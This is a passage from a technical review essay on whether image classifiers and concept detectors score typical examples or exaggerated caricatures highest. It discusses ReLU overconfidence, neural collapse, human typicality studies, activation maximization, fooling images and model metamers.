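Real patients with high scores differ from the synthetic ones. Among the sick, younger patients gain points for their age but lose exactly as many because they tend to have lower blood pressure, so score and age are uncorrelated within the group. If we took the highest scorer from each of many samples of 1,000 sick people, their blood pressure would average about 1.9 standard deviations above that of a typical sick person, but their average age would be the same. These real patients have extreme values of the feature that defines the disease, while the synthetic ones are also extremely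 young. A detector can therefore rank caricatures highest among real examples and something less recognizable highest among artificial ones.

### Far from the training data

Deep networks can learn nonlinear scores, so they could in principle give lower scores to inputs far from the training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that ReLU networks, a very common type, almost always become more confident on such inputs instead.

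The theorem concerns networks built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which output zero for negative inputs and return positive inputs unchanged. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every class score is a linear function of the input.

If we multiply all of a picture's pixel values by a growing number *α*, the input eventually enters a region it never leaves, because there are finitely many regions. From then on, each class score changes linearly with *α*. The score that rises fastest eventually exceeds all the others by a gap that grows without limit, so the softmax probability of that class approaches 1.

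For example, suppose that in the final region the dog score is 0.3*α* + 5 and the wolf score is 0.1*α* + 20. At *α* = 10 the wolf score is 13 points ahead. The scores are equal at *α* = 75, and at *α* = 110 the dog score leads by 7, which gives "dog" a probability of 0.999 if there are no other classes. If the wolf score started further ahead, the dog score would overtake it at a larger *α*, because the dog score grows faster.

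The theorem requires that no two classes have identical weights in a region, since their scores would then stay a fixed distance apart. Hein and colleagues find it hard to imagine a normally trained network that violates this. The result holds for all starting inputs except a set with zero volume in the input space. A more restrictive requirement is that inputs can grow without limit. Pixel values are bounded, so the theorem doesn't directly apply to photographs. Even so, when the researchers altered noise images within the allowed range to raise a classifier's confidence, the altered images had no structure resembling the training images.

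The theorem shows that absurd inputs can get near-certain labels, but not that an absurd "dog" gets a higher dog score than a photograph. Every class's line could slope downward, in which case the winning class is the one whose score falls most slowly. The proof also doesn't determine which class wins. And a picture with every pixel 110 times too bright doesn't exaggerate anything particular to dogs.

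Adjusting the output afterwards doesn't solve the problem. Dividing all scores by a constant doesn't stop the gap between them from growing without limit as inputs become more extreme. Discarding low-confidence answers doesn't help either, because the classifier's confidence on these inputs is high. *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing* (2024) proves that, under certain assumptions, other measures of uncertainty also settle at fixed values as inputs become extreme, so they have a similar problem.

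One remedy is to add the missing negative examples to training. Hein and colleagues trained networks on noise images and rewarded equal probabilities for all classes. The networks remained confident about images close to the noise, so a stronger version of the method searches near each noise image for the most confidently classified image and trains on that. *Optimal Transport-Induced Samples against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence* (2026) continues this approach, but fills half of each training batch with ambiguous artificial inputs.

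A second remedy is to model where the training data lie. *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know* (Meinke and Hein, 2019) fits one set of Gaussians to the task's images and another to a broad collection of other images. Far from the training data, the second set dominates and the classifier gives every class nearly equal probability. The guarantee requires the Gaussians for the other images to be wider than those for the task, the same condition that gave the dog score a finite peak earlier.

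Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, treat the weights of the final layer as uncertain. For a classifier with two classes, this replaces the score *a* with approximately

*z* = *a* / √(1 + π*v*/8),

where *v* is the variance of the score due to the uncertain weights. If the final layer's activations double, *a* doubles and *v* quadruples, so *z* levels off. Starting from *a* = 2 and *v* = 0.5, for instance, *z* is 1.83. It rises to 2.99 when the activations double and can never exceed 4.51. Confidence now has a ceiling below 1, but the more extreme input still gets the higher adjusted score.

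*Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (Rashid, Hacker and colleagues, 2024) adds an extra class for unfamiliar inputs. Its score depends on the squares of the activations, so it eventually exceeds scores that depend on the activations themselves. Far from the data, the dog probability then falls, but the dog score can keep rising. Meinke and Hein's method likewise corrects the probabilities but leaves the underlying class scores in place. Neither method protects someone who uses the raw dog score to rank inputs or generate new ones.

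The doctoral thesis *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) concludes that larger models and datasets reduce overconfidence but do not remove its structural cause.

### What favours typical cases

The simplest way to make typical cases score highest is to score typicality directly. In the first dog example, this could mean dropping the comparison with cats and using the logarithm of the dog density, −(*x* − 2)²/2 plus a constant. This score peaks at the average dog and falls on both sides. A prototype score, which measures how close an input is to the average member of the class, also peaks at the average dog. When features are correlated, the usual measure of distance is the Mahalanobis distance, which counts a deviation as larger if class members rarely vary in that way.

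Saleh and colleagues estimated typicality with a one-class support vector machine, a model trained only on positive examples, which they treat as a way of estimating density. Networks can also be designed so that their scores peak. Hein and colleagues proved that if each class score is a weighted sum of bumps centred on the training examples, all the scores approach zero far from those examples, so every class gets about the same probability there.

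A pure typicality score is poor at telling classes apart. It gives the average cat, at *x* = 0, the same value as an animal at *x* = 4, which is almost certainly a dog. Comparing two typicality scores fixes this, but extreme cases then score above typical ones again. Subtracting half the squared distance to the average dog from half the squared distance to the average cat gives 2*x* − 2 again. A classifier that picks the nearest prototype therefore has an underlying score that keeps rising as *x* increases.

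Density is also hard to estimate for realistic data. Meinke and Hein note that several kinds of powerful generative model assign high likelihoods to inputs far from their training data. They chose Gaussians because they could control the density in those regions. Rashid and colleagues report that fitting Gaussians to a network's activations prevents unlimited confidence on far-away inputs, but is less effective than the best methods at recognizing when a realistic image is unfamiliar.

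Layer normalization rescales each activation vector to a standard size. Rashid and colleagues point out that scores computed afterward can't grow without limit. Batch normalization doesn't guarantee such a limit, because it keeps activations in range for the training data but not for unfamiliar inputs.

Limiting the score doesn't make the typical case score highest. If all activation vectors have the same length, *w* · *z* is largest for the vector that points along *w*. If a typical dog's activations point 39 degrees away from *w*, their contribution to the score is 78 percent of the maximum. An input can still score higher if the balance of its activations shifts towards *w*, much as a colour can in the geometric model of animal responses.

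Bounded inputs have a similar effect. A linear detector that reads pixel values between 0 and 1 gives its highest score when every pixel with a positive weight is at 1 and every pixel with a negative weight is at 0. That score is finite, but the image that produces it has every pixel at its limit, unlike any ordinary photograph.

Training can also shrink the differences between typical and extreme cases. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained 480 image classifiers on seven datasets and continued long after the networks stopped making errors on the training images. In the final layer, the activations for images of the same class gathered ever more tightly around their average, a process the researchers named neural collapse. The class averages also became equally far apart, each class's weight vector came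 to point towards its average, and the classifier increasingly chose the class with the nearest average.

If collapse were complete, every training picture of a dog, typical or unusual, would have the same activations and the same dog score. Artificial inputs could still score higher. Because the weight vector points towards the class average, an input that produced the same activations at twice the strength would get twice the score, apart from the constant term.

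Collapse is also often far from complete. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026) measured the spread within each class relative to the size of the class average. The ratio was about 0.00075 for MNIST, a simple set of handwritten digits, but 0.33 for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) found no strong evidence of collapse within the usual number of training steps on two image and two text datasets. *MahaVar* (2026), however, notes that trends towards collapse appear across many architectures before training has converged.

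Collapse on training images need not carry over to new ones. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) shows a classifier that does not collapse on test images, and describes cases in which more collapse on the training set goes with worse performance on new data. A detector in use mostly receives new inputs, whose scores can still differ.

Language models keep even more of this variation. In *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, Abrahao (2026) studied 14 models, treating each possible next token as a class. Differences between contexts with the same next token made up 79 to 91 percent of the variance in activations in 13 of the models, and 69 percent in the other. The share was similar in models with 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. Abrahao argues that this variation stores information about the context that the model needs for its predictions,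 so further training should not remove it. These classes are tokens, not concepts such as deception, but the result gives little reason to expect a language model's activations for all instances of a concept to gather at one point.

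## Do image classifiers give typical pictures the highest scores?

Among ordinary photographs, image classifiers tend to give higher scores to the ones people consider typical. But the agreement is loose, and the evidence is weakest for the highest-scoring pictures.

*Deep Neural Networks Predict Category Typicality Ratings for Images* (Lake, Zaremba and colleagues, 2015) was among the first papers to compare classifier scores with human ratings of typicality. The researchers took eight everyday categories, including bananas, coffee mugs and pillows, and found 16 new photographs for each that varied as much as possible. Thirty people rated how well each picture fitted their idea of the category, and three image classifiers of the time, OverFeat, AlexNet and GoogLeNet, scored the same pictures. The researchers then compared the ratings and scores using rank correlation, which is 1 when two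 orderings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated.

Averaged over the eight categories, the correlation between people's ratings and the raw scores was 0.65 for OverFeat, 0.67 for AlexNet and 0.69 for GoogLeNet. With softmax probabilities, the correlations were 0.67, 0.67 and 0.63, so the choice made little difference. Ratings from two random halves of the participants correlated much more strongly with each other, at 0.92. The correlation was only 0.28 for an older type of classifier that counts simple visual features.

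The averages hide large differences between categories. For coffee mugs, AlexNet and GoogLeNet both reached 0.84, but for teapots no network did better than 0.38 and GoogLeNet got 0.07. Some disagreements were mistakes, such as when a network classified a red bathtub as a dining table. Others probably came from the training photographs. OverFeat scored decorative couch pillows above bed pillows, while people ranked them the other way around, and its training set contained oddly few bed pillows.

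The bananas are the most relevant case for caricatures. People gave their highest ratings to yellow bananas without spots, and Lake and colleagues suggest that they were judging by an ideal, since most real bananas have flaws. OverFeat scored a greenish plantain and a spotted banana about as high as the perfect ones, so its scores favoured the extreme less than people's ratings did.

Lake and colleagues also tried a measure that ignores the class score. They averaged a network's activations over a category's 1,300 training pictures and measured how closely each new picture's activations matched the direction of that average. In the top layer of OverFeat and AlexNet, this predicted people's ratings as well as the class score did, with a correlation of 0.67. We therefore can't tell from this experiment whether typical pictures score well because they are near the middle of their category or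 because they are far from other categories.

### The centre, the crowd or the extreme

Inbar and Golan tried to separate these explanations by comparing three models of a category. A prototype model gives its highest score to the average member. An exemplar model stores individual members and gives its highest score where they are most densely clustered. A linear decision-bound model works like a classifier's output, so its score keeps rising with distance from the boundary.

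Suppose dogs came in a short-muzzled group and a long-muzzled group, with few in between, and cats had shorter muzzles than either. The prototype model would give the highest score to the rare dog with a medium muzzle, the exemplar model to dogs with muzzles of the two common lengths, and the decision-bound model to the dog with the longest muzzle.

Inbar and Golan fitted each of the three models to the activations of five vision transformers, which process a picture as a grid of patches, making 15 combinations. One transformer was trained to classify photographs from ImageNet. CLIP and SLIP were trained to match pictures with text, and SimCLR and DINOv2 were trained on pictures without labels.

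The human data came from an earlier experiment in which 30 to 33 people looked at five pictures from a category and chose the most typical and the least typical. Inbar and Golan kept the 785 categories in which all five pictures clearly belonged. A model had to predict both choices, which guessing would get right 5 percent of the time because there are 20 possible pairs. The best combination was right 15.3 percent of the time. Predicting each participant's choices from those of the other participants was right 32.75 percent of the time, which serves as a ceiling. The best combination's score was a little over a third of the way from guessing to that ceiling.

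That best model was the prototype model with the ImageNet classifier's activations. This weakly suggests that people judge typicality by closeness to the average, but no combination was significantly better than all the others. The decision-bound model, which favours extremes, was clearly the best at sorting pictures into categories, as expected, since it was fitted to do that. But it had no advantage in predicting which pictures people find typical.

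The 15 combinations make different predictions. Inbar and Golan showed this by simulating participants who followed one combination exactly. That combination reached the ceiling and beat the other 14. The combinations' similar results on real people therefore suggest that none of them comes close to how people judge.

Pictures of a single person give some support to the exemplar model. In *Modeling face-Identity “likeness” with a convolutional neural network trained for face identification*, Parde and O'Toole (2024) had 50 participants rate how good a likeness each picture was. The pictures showed 72 people, each from five viewpoints in four kinds of lighting. The ratings followed the pattern predicted from a face-recognition network's activations when a good likeness was defined as a picture with many similar pictures of the same person nearby. Closeness to the person's average did not reproduce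 the pattern, and nothing in the result favours exaggeration.

In *What is the doggest dog?*, Filus and Domańska (2025) extracted "prototypes" and "anti-prototypes", the most and least typical members of a category, from 42 networks of several designs. The typicality rankings seem to have been fairly similar across networks, and they largely matched human judgments. This makes it less likely that Lake and colleagues' correlations were peculiar to three old classifiers. But networks can rank typicality similarly and still give their highest class scores to images that are not the most typical.

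### Kinds of bird and pictures of birds

Kinds of thing, as well as single pictures, can be more or less typical of a category. A robin, for example, is a more typical bird than a penguin. Vemuri and colleagues tested this kind-level typicality in 27 categories. For each kind, they averaged a network's activations over many pictures and measured how close this average was to the average for the whole category. For the vision networks, this closeness correlated very weakly with human judgments of typicality, between 0.015 and 0.146. The best language model, which received only the names, reached 0.429.

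Some of this gap probably comes from the human measure, which is the share of people who write down "robin" when asked to name birds. That share depends partly on how often people talk about robins, which can't be seen in a photograph.

CLIP allows a more direct comparison because it computes a score for how well a picture matches a category name, and this score is a concept detector in the sense used here. Averaged over each kind's pictures, the score had a correlation of 0.095 with human typicality, compared with 0.265 for closeness to the category's average picture in the same network. Both figures varied a lot between categories, so the difference is only suggestive, but closeness to the average again tracked typicality better than the detector's own score did.

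The results of these tests depend heavily on which pictures are used. When Vemuri and colleagues picked one photograph at random for each kind of bird and repeated this 100 times, the correlation for one network ranged from −0.247 to 0.469.

### When the score and typicality disagree

Some researchers reject the class score as a measure of typicality. Vidal Pino, Nascimento and Campos (2021), in *Introducing the structural bases of typicality effects in deep learning*, compared it with distance from a prototype, using two classifiers trained on ImageNet. They built each prototype from the average features of a category's typical members. They calculated a picture's distance by adding up the absolute differences between its features and the prototype's, each multiplied by the absolute value of that feature's weight in the class score.

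Vidal Pino and colleagues found correlations between score and distance ranging from −0.3 to 0.3. The correlation would be strongly negative if typical pictures had the highest scores. Pictures with the same score could look very different, while pictures at the same distance looked about equally representative of the category.

For example, suppose a detector adds two features, each with a weight of 1, and the prototype has a value of 5 on both.

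| Picture | Score | Distance from prototype |
|---|---|---|
| (5, 5) | 10 | 0 |
| (7, 3) | 10 | 4 |
| (7, 7) | 14 | 4 |
| (3, 3) | 6 | 4 |

In the score, a surplus in one feature can offset a shortage in another, but both increase the distance from the prototype. The picture at (7, 7) has more of every feature the detector responds to, so it scores higher than the prototype. If a category's pictures lie on all sides of the prototype, the correlation between score and distance will be close to zero.

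This is some of the most direct evidence that typical photographs do not get the highest scores, but Vidal Pino and colleagues had no human ratings, so they judged by eye how representative the pictures looked. Their distance measure also depends on the same features and weights as the score.

The answer also depends on how "typical" is defined. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018) defines an item's typicality as its position along the axis that distinguishes its category from others. The network's response along that axis must then rise with typicality. If muzzle length distinguishes dogs from other animals, for example, the dog with the longest muzzle is the most typical dog. This definition can't be used to test whether extreme cases score higher than typical ones, because it counts the most extreme cases as the most typical.

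In *Beyond Confidence*, Yuksekgonul, Zou and colleagues (2023) studied the related problem of atypical pictures that a classifier labels with high confidence, meaning a high softmax probability for the top class. They fitted a Gaussian to each class's activations in a late layer and called an input atypical if it had low density under every class's Gaussian. Among inputs with similar confidence, the classifier was less accurate on the more atypical ones, so it was more overconfident about them.

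They also proved a version of this for logistic regression with Gaussian data. If two inputs have the same score but one is much further from the average, the further one must differ from the average mostly in directions that the fitted weights ignore. The weights are slightly wrong because they come from a limited sample, so some of the ignored directions do matter, and the errors have a larger effect on inputs further from the average. The overconfidence grows with fewer training examples.

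One of their examples of an atypical picture with high confidence is a toy hog, unlike the hogs the model had seen in training. A toy can be a kind of caricature, so this example shows that a classifier can assign high confidence to something like a caricature, but not that toy hogs score higher than photographs of real ones.

### Faces with the exaggeration turned up

Photographs rarely differ only in how exaggerated they are, but computer models of faces can change exaggeration alone. Hill and colleagues used one to test two face-recognition networks. They varied how far each person's face deviated from the average across five levels, with the true face at 100 percent.

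The networks had learned from photographs of other people and had no output for any of the 140 heads. They recognized a face by comparing the activations it produced with those produced by another picture. The table gives the probability that a network's activations are more similar for two pictures of the same person than for two pictures of different people of the same sex. A value of 0.5 is chance level.

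| Strength of the person's features | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | 125% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger network | 0.735 | 0.979 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Smaller network | 0.673 | 0.911 | 0.983 | 0.996 | 0.998 |

Almost all of the improvement comes before exaggeration reaches 100 percent, the level of the true face. Beyond that, the larger network had no room left to improve, and the smaller one halved an already small error. Stronger exaggeration might have been more informative, but the experiment stopped at 125 percent.

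Hill and colleagues also compared each true face with its altered versions. The 75 and 125 percent versions were both nearly as similar to the true face as different pictures of the true face were to one another. A detector that stores someone's true face and scores new pictures by similarity would therefore be unlikely to score the caricature higher. A classifier with a separate output for each person might behave differently, because training would lower each output's response to everyone else's face. Hill and colleagues removed that final layer before testing, so their results don't show whether it would.

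A later experiment used stronger caricatures and a different task. In *Varying sex and identity of faces affects face categorization differently in humans*, Bülthoff, Manno and Zhao (2023) asked 40 people to judge whether faces shown at 60, 100 and 140 percent strength were male or female. For faces that none of the participants knew, accuracy fell as strength increased, from 95.9 percent at 60 percent strength to 89.4 percent for the true faces and 86.2 percent for the caricatures.

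This happened because the caricatures exaggerated what set each person apart from others of the same sex, not what sets men apart from women. Bülthoff and colleagues moved each man's face away from the average man's and each woman's away from the average woman's. A caricatured man's face was therefore unusual for a man, but not more male. The prediction that extreme cases score highest applies only to exaggeration away from the contrast set, which here is the other sex. This experiment deliberately avoided that kind of exaggeration.

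Bülthoff and colleagues also trained three classifiers to tell male from female faces, using features from networks such as AlexNet and ResNet50. The classifiers responded to the altered faces differently from people, so good human performance on a type of face is a poor guide to how a network will handle it.

Drawn caricatures are a harder test because the artist changes line, shading and texture along with the shape of features such as the nose, so a detector may give a drawing a low score for reasons other than the exaggeration. *WebCaricature* (2017), a collection of caricatures and photographs for testing recognition systems, describes drawn caricatures as difficult because artists differ in style as well as in what they exaggerate. *WarpGAN* (2018) describes a network that turns photographs into caricatures. Two face-recognition systems matched the network's caricatures to real photographs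 more accurately than they matched hand-drawn ones, although caricature experts rated the hand-drawn ones more highly.

### The very top of the ranking

Even with a correlation of 0.67, the highest-scoring picture in a large collection usually isn't close to being the most typical. Lewis (2014), in *Why the tails come apart*, explains that when two measures are imperfectly correlated, the item at the extreme of one is seldom at the extreme of the other. Sibuya (1960), in *Bivariate extreme statistics, I*, had already proved that the largest values of two such measures become independent as the sample grows, if the measures follow a joint Gaussian distribution.

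If score and typicality follow such a distribution with a correlation of 0.67, about two pictures in a set of 16 would usually be more typical than the one with the highest score. That number rises to about 17 in a set of 1,300 and about 560 in a set of a million. The top scorer would still be far more typical than most pictures, since 17 is only a little over 1 percent of 1,300. Imperfect correlation alone explains why the highest-scoring dog isn't the most typical one, but it doesn't make that dog a caricature.

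For that to happen, the relationship has to change direction near the top. A correlation over the whole range can easily miss such a change, because a network can get a good correlation just by giving low scores to atypical pictures. If a network ranked the eight least typical of 16 pictures exactly as people do but reversed the order of the eight most typical, its highest-scoring picture would be only eighth in people's ranking. The rank correlation would still be 0.75, higher than the average for any of the networks that Lake and colleagues tested.

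So typicality and classifier scores agree moderately well across the range from poor examples to good ones. Among the good examples, the evidence is limited and mixed. The banana results suggest that scores level off, while Vidal Pino and colleagues' correlations suggest that scores have little to do with distance from the centre. Neither result shows exaggerated photographs getting the highest scores.

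Small sets of pictures could hardly have shown whether classifiers score caricatures above typical pictures, because such sets rarely include extreme examples. The highest of five random draws from a bell curve is on average only 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of 16 only 1.8. A better test would take the hundred highest-scoring photographs from many thousands, mix them with ordinary ones, and ask people to rate how typical each one is.

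## What appears when an input is optimized to maximize a detector?

Photographs cover only some of the images a detector could score, so researchers generate images, using the score as a guide to find the highest-scoring one. This is called activation maximization, or feature visualization. The resulting images often score higher than every photograph in a large collection. Some are recognizable exaggerations and others look like noise, depending largely on the limits researchers put on the search.

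### How the search works

Training adjusts a network's weights while the pictures stay fixed. Activation maximization keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the picture. The researcher usually starts from random noise and computes the gradient, which gives, for each pixel, how much the score would change if that pixel changed slightly. The next step is to move every pixel a little in the direction that raises the score, then compute the gradient again. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) gives the step as

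*x* ← *x* + *η* · ∂*f*/∂*x*,

where *x* is the picture, *f* is the score and *η* is the step size. The climb can end at a local peak, where no small change helps even though a very different picture would score higher.

The disease detector from the earlier example computes its score as 2.78 × blood pressure − 2.22 × age − 1.39. If the search starts from a typical sick person at (1, 0), the initial score is 1.39. With a step size of 0.1, each step adds about 0.28 to blood pressure and subtracts about 0.22 from age. After ten steps, the imaginary patient is at (3.78, −2.22) and scores 14.0. Further steps would keep raising the score, however unrealistic the patient becomes.

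Now suppose we penalize departures from the way real patients vary by subtracting half the squared Mahalanobis distance from the typical sick person. The optimization then stops at (2, 0), with a score of 4.17. Age is back at the average, and blood pressure is twice as far from the healthy average as a typical sick person's. By the formula that Hill and colleagues used for faces, this is a caricature with *k* = 2. A weaker penalty would allow more exaggeration in the same direction. So optimizing for the same detector can produce either a caricature or an unrealistic patient, and the unrealistic patient scores much higher.

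The calculation is exact because the detector is linear and the features are Gaussian. Nobody has a formula for how natural pictures vary, so engineers use rough substitutes. *SALVE* (2025) describes penalties for large pixel values and for abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels, and random transformations of the picture at every step. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) uses a stricter method called MACO, which treats a picture as a sum of waves. It fixes the strength of each wave to keep the picture statistically close to photographs, and the search changes only how the waves line up. A third approach generates the picture with a model and searches over the model's inputs instead of over pixels.

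### How much the constraint decides

In *DiG-IN*, Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein studied neuron 870 in an image classifier. Earlier researchers had linked it to the class "fiddler crab" but suspected that it responded to something other than the crab. A test photograph of a crab gave the neuron an activation of 2.24. Augustin and colleagues then edited the photograph in whatever way raised the activation, using a diffusion model, a network that generates realistic pictures, to constrain the changes. The activation reached 5.74, and the picture gained more sand. An earlier method without the diffusion model reached 9.76 but produced mostly artificial patterns.

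The classifier's confidence in "fiddler crab" rose from 0.93 to 0.99 for the sandier picture and fell to zero for the patterned one. A neuron linked to "prairie chicken" had an activation of 3.23 for a photograph, 5.88 for a version with more dry grass, and 14.07 for artificial patterns. The comparison is not entirely fair, because Augustin and colleagues also penalized changes to the animal itself, which limited their search. Still, the recognizable pictures exaggerate sand and grass rather than crabs and birds, which shows that a search can produce a clear caricature of the background instead of the animal.

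*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) compared methods at similar activations. The researchers took 100 latents from a variant of a sparse autoencoder trained on the vision network DINOv3 and generated four pictures per latent with each of three methods. Four raters, who did not know which method had made which pictures, scored each set from 1 to 4 on how clearly it showed a shared meaning. MACO's pictures averaged 1.92, and those from the paper's own method, which uses a diffusion model, averaged 2.92. Their mean activations were almost the same, at 16.5 and 16.2. Four raters are few, but the result suggests that clear and obscure pictures can produce the same level of activation.

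Their method also changes the goal of the search. Instead of looking for the single best picture, it draws pictures at random with probability proportional to

*p*(*x*) · exp(*β* · *s*(*x*)),

where *p*(*x*) is how common a picture is among natural ones, *s*(*x*) is its score, and *β* sets how strongly to favour high scores. Applied to the sick patients with *β* = 1, this rule moves the average draw from (1, 0) to (2, 0), the same caricature as before, and the draws vary around it as real patients do.

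Zhou and colleagues argue that the best picture can be unlike natural ones even if the penalty is reasonable. For example, if a coin lands heads 60 percent of the time, the most likely sequence of 10,000 tosses is all heads, but a typical sequence has about 6,000 heads. A picture has more than 10,000 pixels, so the most probable picture can be just as unusual.

### Artificial inputs that outscore every photograph

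Few studies compare an optimized picture's raw score with the scores of a very large collection of photographs. *Gradient-Free Activation Maximization for Identifying Effective Stimuli* (Xiao and Kreiman, 2019) does so with a method called XDream, which needs no gradient and so also works on a brain. XDream uses a generative network to turn a list of numbers, called a code, into a picture. It starts with 20 codes, scores their pictures, mixes the codes of the better ones, adds random changes, and repeats for 500 generations.

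One of Xiao and Kreiman's examples is a class output, read before softmax, of CaffeNet, a classifier nearly identical to AlexNet. The highest-scoring of 1,431,167 ImageNet photographs scored 40.55, although the network had trained on most of them. The highest-scoring picture in XDream's final generation scored 72.42, about 79 percent more. Xiao and Kreiman repeated the search on about 100 units in each of four layers of seven networks, and in the vast majority of cases the optimized picture scored higher than every photograph.

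These scores are lower bounds on the maximum possible. Starting the search from the photographs that most activated a unit, instead of from random codes, gave somewhat higher scores in the later layers, so the usual search had not always found the maximum. When Xiao and Kreiman evolved pixels directly, without the generator, the search did poorly except in an early layer.

XDream's image for CaffeNet's "loudspeaker" output has features reminiscent of loudspeakers but doesn't depict a realistic one. In general, XDream's images are neither clear caricatures nor random noise. Such images are possible because, as *Visual prototypes in the ventral stream are attuned to complexity* explains, the generator can combine contours, spots, colours and textures in ways that need not resemble any object.

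TRIBE v2, a Meta model, predicts activity across the human cortex from video. In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, Bladon and Bent (2026) optimized still pictures for seven brain areas, including the fusiform face area, which responds more to faces than to other objects. They increased the predicted activity of the target area while lowering the average elsewhere, because otherwise the pictures tended to raise predicted activity in many areas at once.

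| Picture | Predicted activity in the face area |
|---|---|
| Random noise (average of five) | −0.020 |
| Drawing of a face | 0.039 |
| Photograph of a face | 0.080 |
| Optimized picture | 0.339 |

The optimized picture's response is about four times the photograph's, but this ratio depends on the baseline, because zero on this scale is roughly average activity. If responses are measured relative to the response to random noise, the ratio is 3.6. The comparison uses only one photograph, and another face might have scored higher. Nobody showed the optimized picture to a person in a scanner, so the result is evidence about the model, not the brain.

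Bladon and Bent saw eyes, noses and mouths in the pictures from all five runs for the face area. They used no generative model, so these features did not come from a network already able to draw faces. But Bladon and Bent knew which area they were targeting, and the most face-like picture did not have the highest score. For an area that responds to scenes, the search produced parallel lines that they declined to interpret.

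Limiting the search to grayscale made the faces cleaner and barely changed the score, which was 0.339 in grayscale and 0.343 in colour. In the colour version, a fine artificial texture covered the face. Colour triples the number of values that the search can adjust, and the extra values apparently added texture instead of improving the face.

### Do people recognize the pictures?

Nguyen and colleagues hoped their evolved pictures would be recognizable, but most were not. Their explanation is that a picture needs only features that distinguish a class from the others, not everything its members typically have. Many of their pictures repeat one such feature many times. When they erased some of the copies, the classifier's confidence often fell slightly. Repeating a feature exaggerates it in a way, but a picture with many pairs of fox ears can still be hard to recognize as a fox.

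Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether the pictures depend on one network's quirks. They evolved pictures on one network and ran them through another that differed only in its random starting weights. On average, the second network gave the same top label to 64 percent of the pictures, but both networks were at least 99 percent confident in only 6 percent. The pictures therefore contain features that other networks also use, along with details fitted to one network.

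Adding fooling pictures to the contrast set had mixed results. On handwritten digits, 15 rounds of retraining did not help, because evolution kept finding new pictures that the network labelled with near certainty. On ImageNet, one round cut the median confidence from 88 to 12 percent. But the retrained network also labelled as "fooling" 45 of 70 recognizable pictures that people had bred with the same kind of generator, because it had learned the generator's style instead of how to tell recognizable pictures from nonsense.

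"Unrecognizable" may be too strong a word for many of these pictures. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2018) showed 48 of them to 200 people and asked them which of two labels the machine had chosen. Participants were right 74 percent of the time, where chance was 50 percent. Other groups of participants did better than chance even when the alternative was the machine's second choice, such as "pretzel" for a picture labelled "bagel".

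Zhou and Firestone then offered all 48 labels at once. The machine's label was among the five most popular answers for 63 percent of the pictures, compared with about 10 percent expected by chance. When they asked people "What is this?" with the same 48 labels, people also agreed with the machine more often than chance for most pictures. Even for eight pictures that looked like television static, people who had seen example photographs of the class matched each picture to its label more often than chance.

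This shows that many fooling pictures contain clues that people can use, but not that people see a bagel in an orange blob, because every test supplied the possible answers. Someone choosing between "bagel" and "pinwheel" can pick the right one from colour alone.

Some unrecognizable images score the same as ordinary photographs, so an image doesn't have to maximize a detector to be unrecognizable. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) altered noise images until their activations at a chosen layer matched those of a particular photograph. People then sorted these images, called model metamers, into 16 categories. For ten standard vision networks, people could recognize metamers made from early layers, but their accuracy fell to near chance for the last layers. Networks trained without labels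 gave similar results, and metamers of spoken words from late layers of two speech networks sounded like noise.

Metamers are a problem for any detector that reads a late layer. If a noisy picture and a photograph of a dog produce almost the same activations in that layer, the detector gives them almost the same score. So even a score typical of dog photographs doesn't guarantee that a person could see a dog in the picture.

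### Networks whose maxima look like the concept

Changing the detector can help more than constraining the search. At each step, adversarial training finds a small change to a picture that pushes the network towards a wrong label, then trains the network to give the right label anyway. This should weaken the network's response to many changes that raise a score without altering what people see, so a search for a high score then has to make visible changes.

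Pictures optimized to maximize a classifier's response to a concept can look strikingly like the concept. *Sensory Optimization* (Evans, 2019) reproduces examples for the classes "dog", "bird" and "insect", and all three resemble animals. Evans finds this surprising because the network had learned only to tell the classes apart. It could in principle distinguish zebras from horses by their stripes without representing the rest of the animal. However, the search started from colours and shapes typical of the class's training photographs and could move only a limited distance from them, which helped produce the resemblance.

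Feather and colleagues found that metamers from adversarially trained networks were more recognizable than those from standard networks. Training on random changes of the same size did not have this effect. Adding a smoothness penalty to the search on a standard network also made metamers more recognizable, but less so than adversarial training. Still, people did not fully recognize the late-layer metamers of any network.

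Resistance to small changes does not seem to be the whole explanation. Across 25 adversarially trained networks, Feather and colleagues found no significant correlation between how well a network resisted such changes and how recognizable its metamers were.

Augustin and colleagues searched for pictures that an adversarially trained classifier labelled confidently and a standard one did not. They began with realistic pictures of animals such as koalas and brown bears. The optimized versions kept the animals' shapes but had smooth, cartoon-like surfaces, and the standard classifier's confidence dropped to almost zero. Cartoons simplify as well as exaggerate, and here simplification alone was enough to make the two classifiers disagree. Because the search also lowered the standard classifier's confidence, the results do not show which pictures would maximize the adversarially trained classifier's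 score alone.

### The same search on living neurons

Three teams applied these methods to animals in 2019. Carlos Ponce and colleagues used XDream on monkeys, with a neuron's firing rate as the score. According to Xiao and Kreiman, neurons responded more strongly to the evolved pictures than to a large set of natural pictures. Pouya Bashivan and colleagues instead fitted a network model to the responses of neurons in V4, a middle stage of the monkey's visual system. They optimized pictures on the model, then showed them to the monkeys. Edgar Walker and colleagues took a similar approach with mice. *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization* (2025) extends this approach to models of the human visual cortex.

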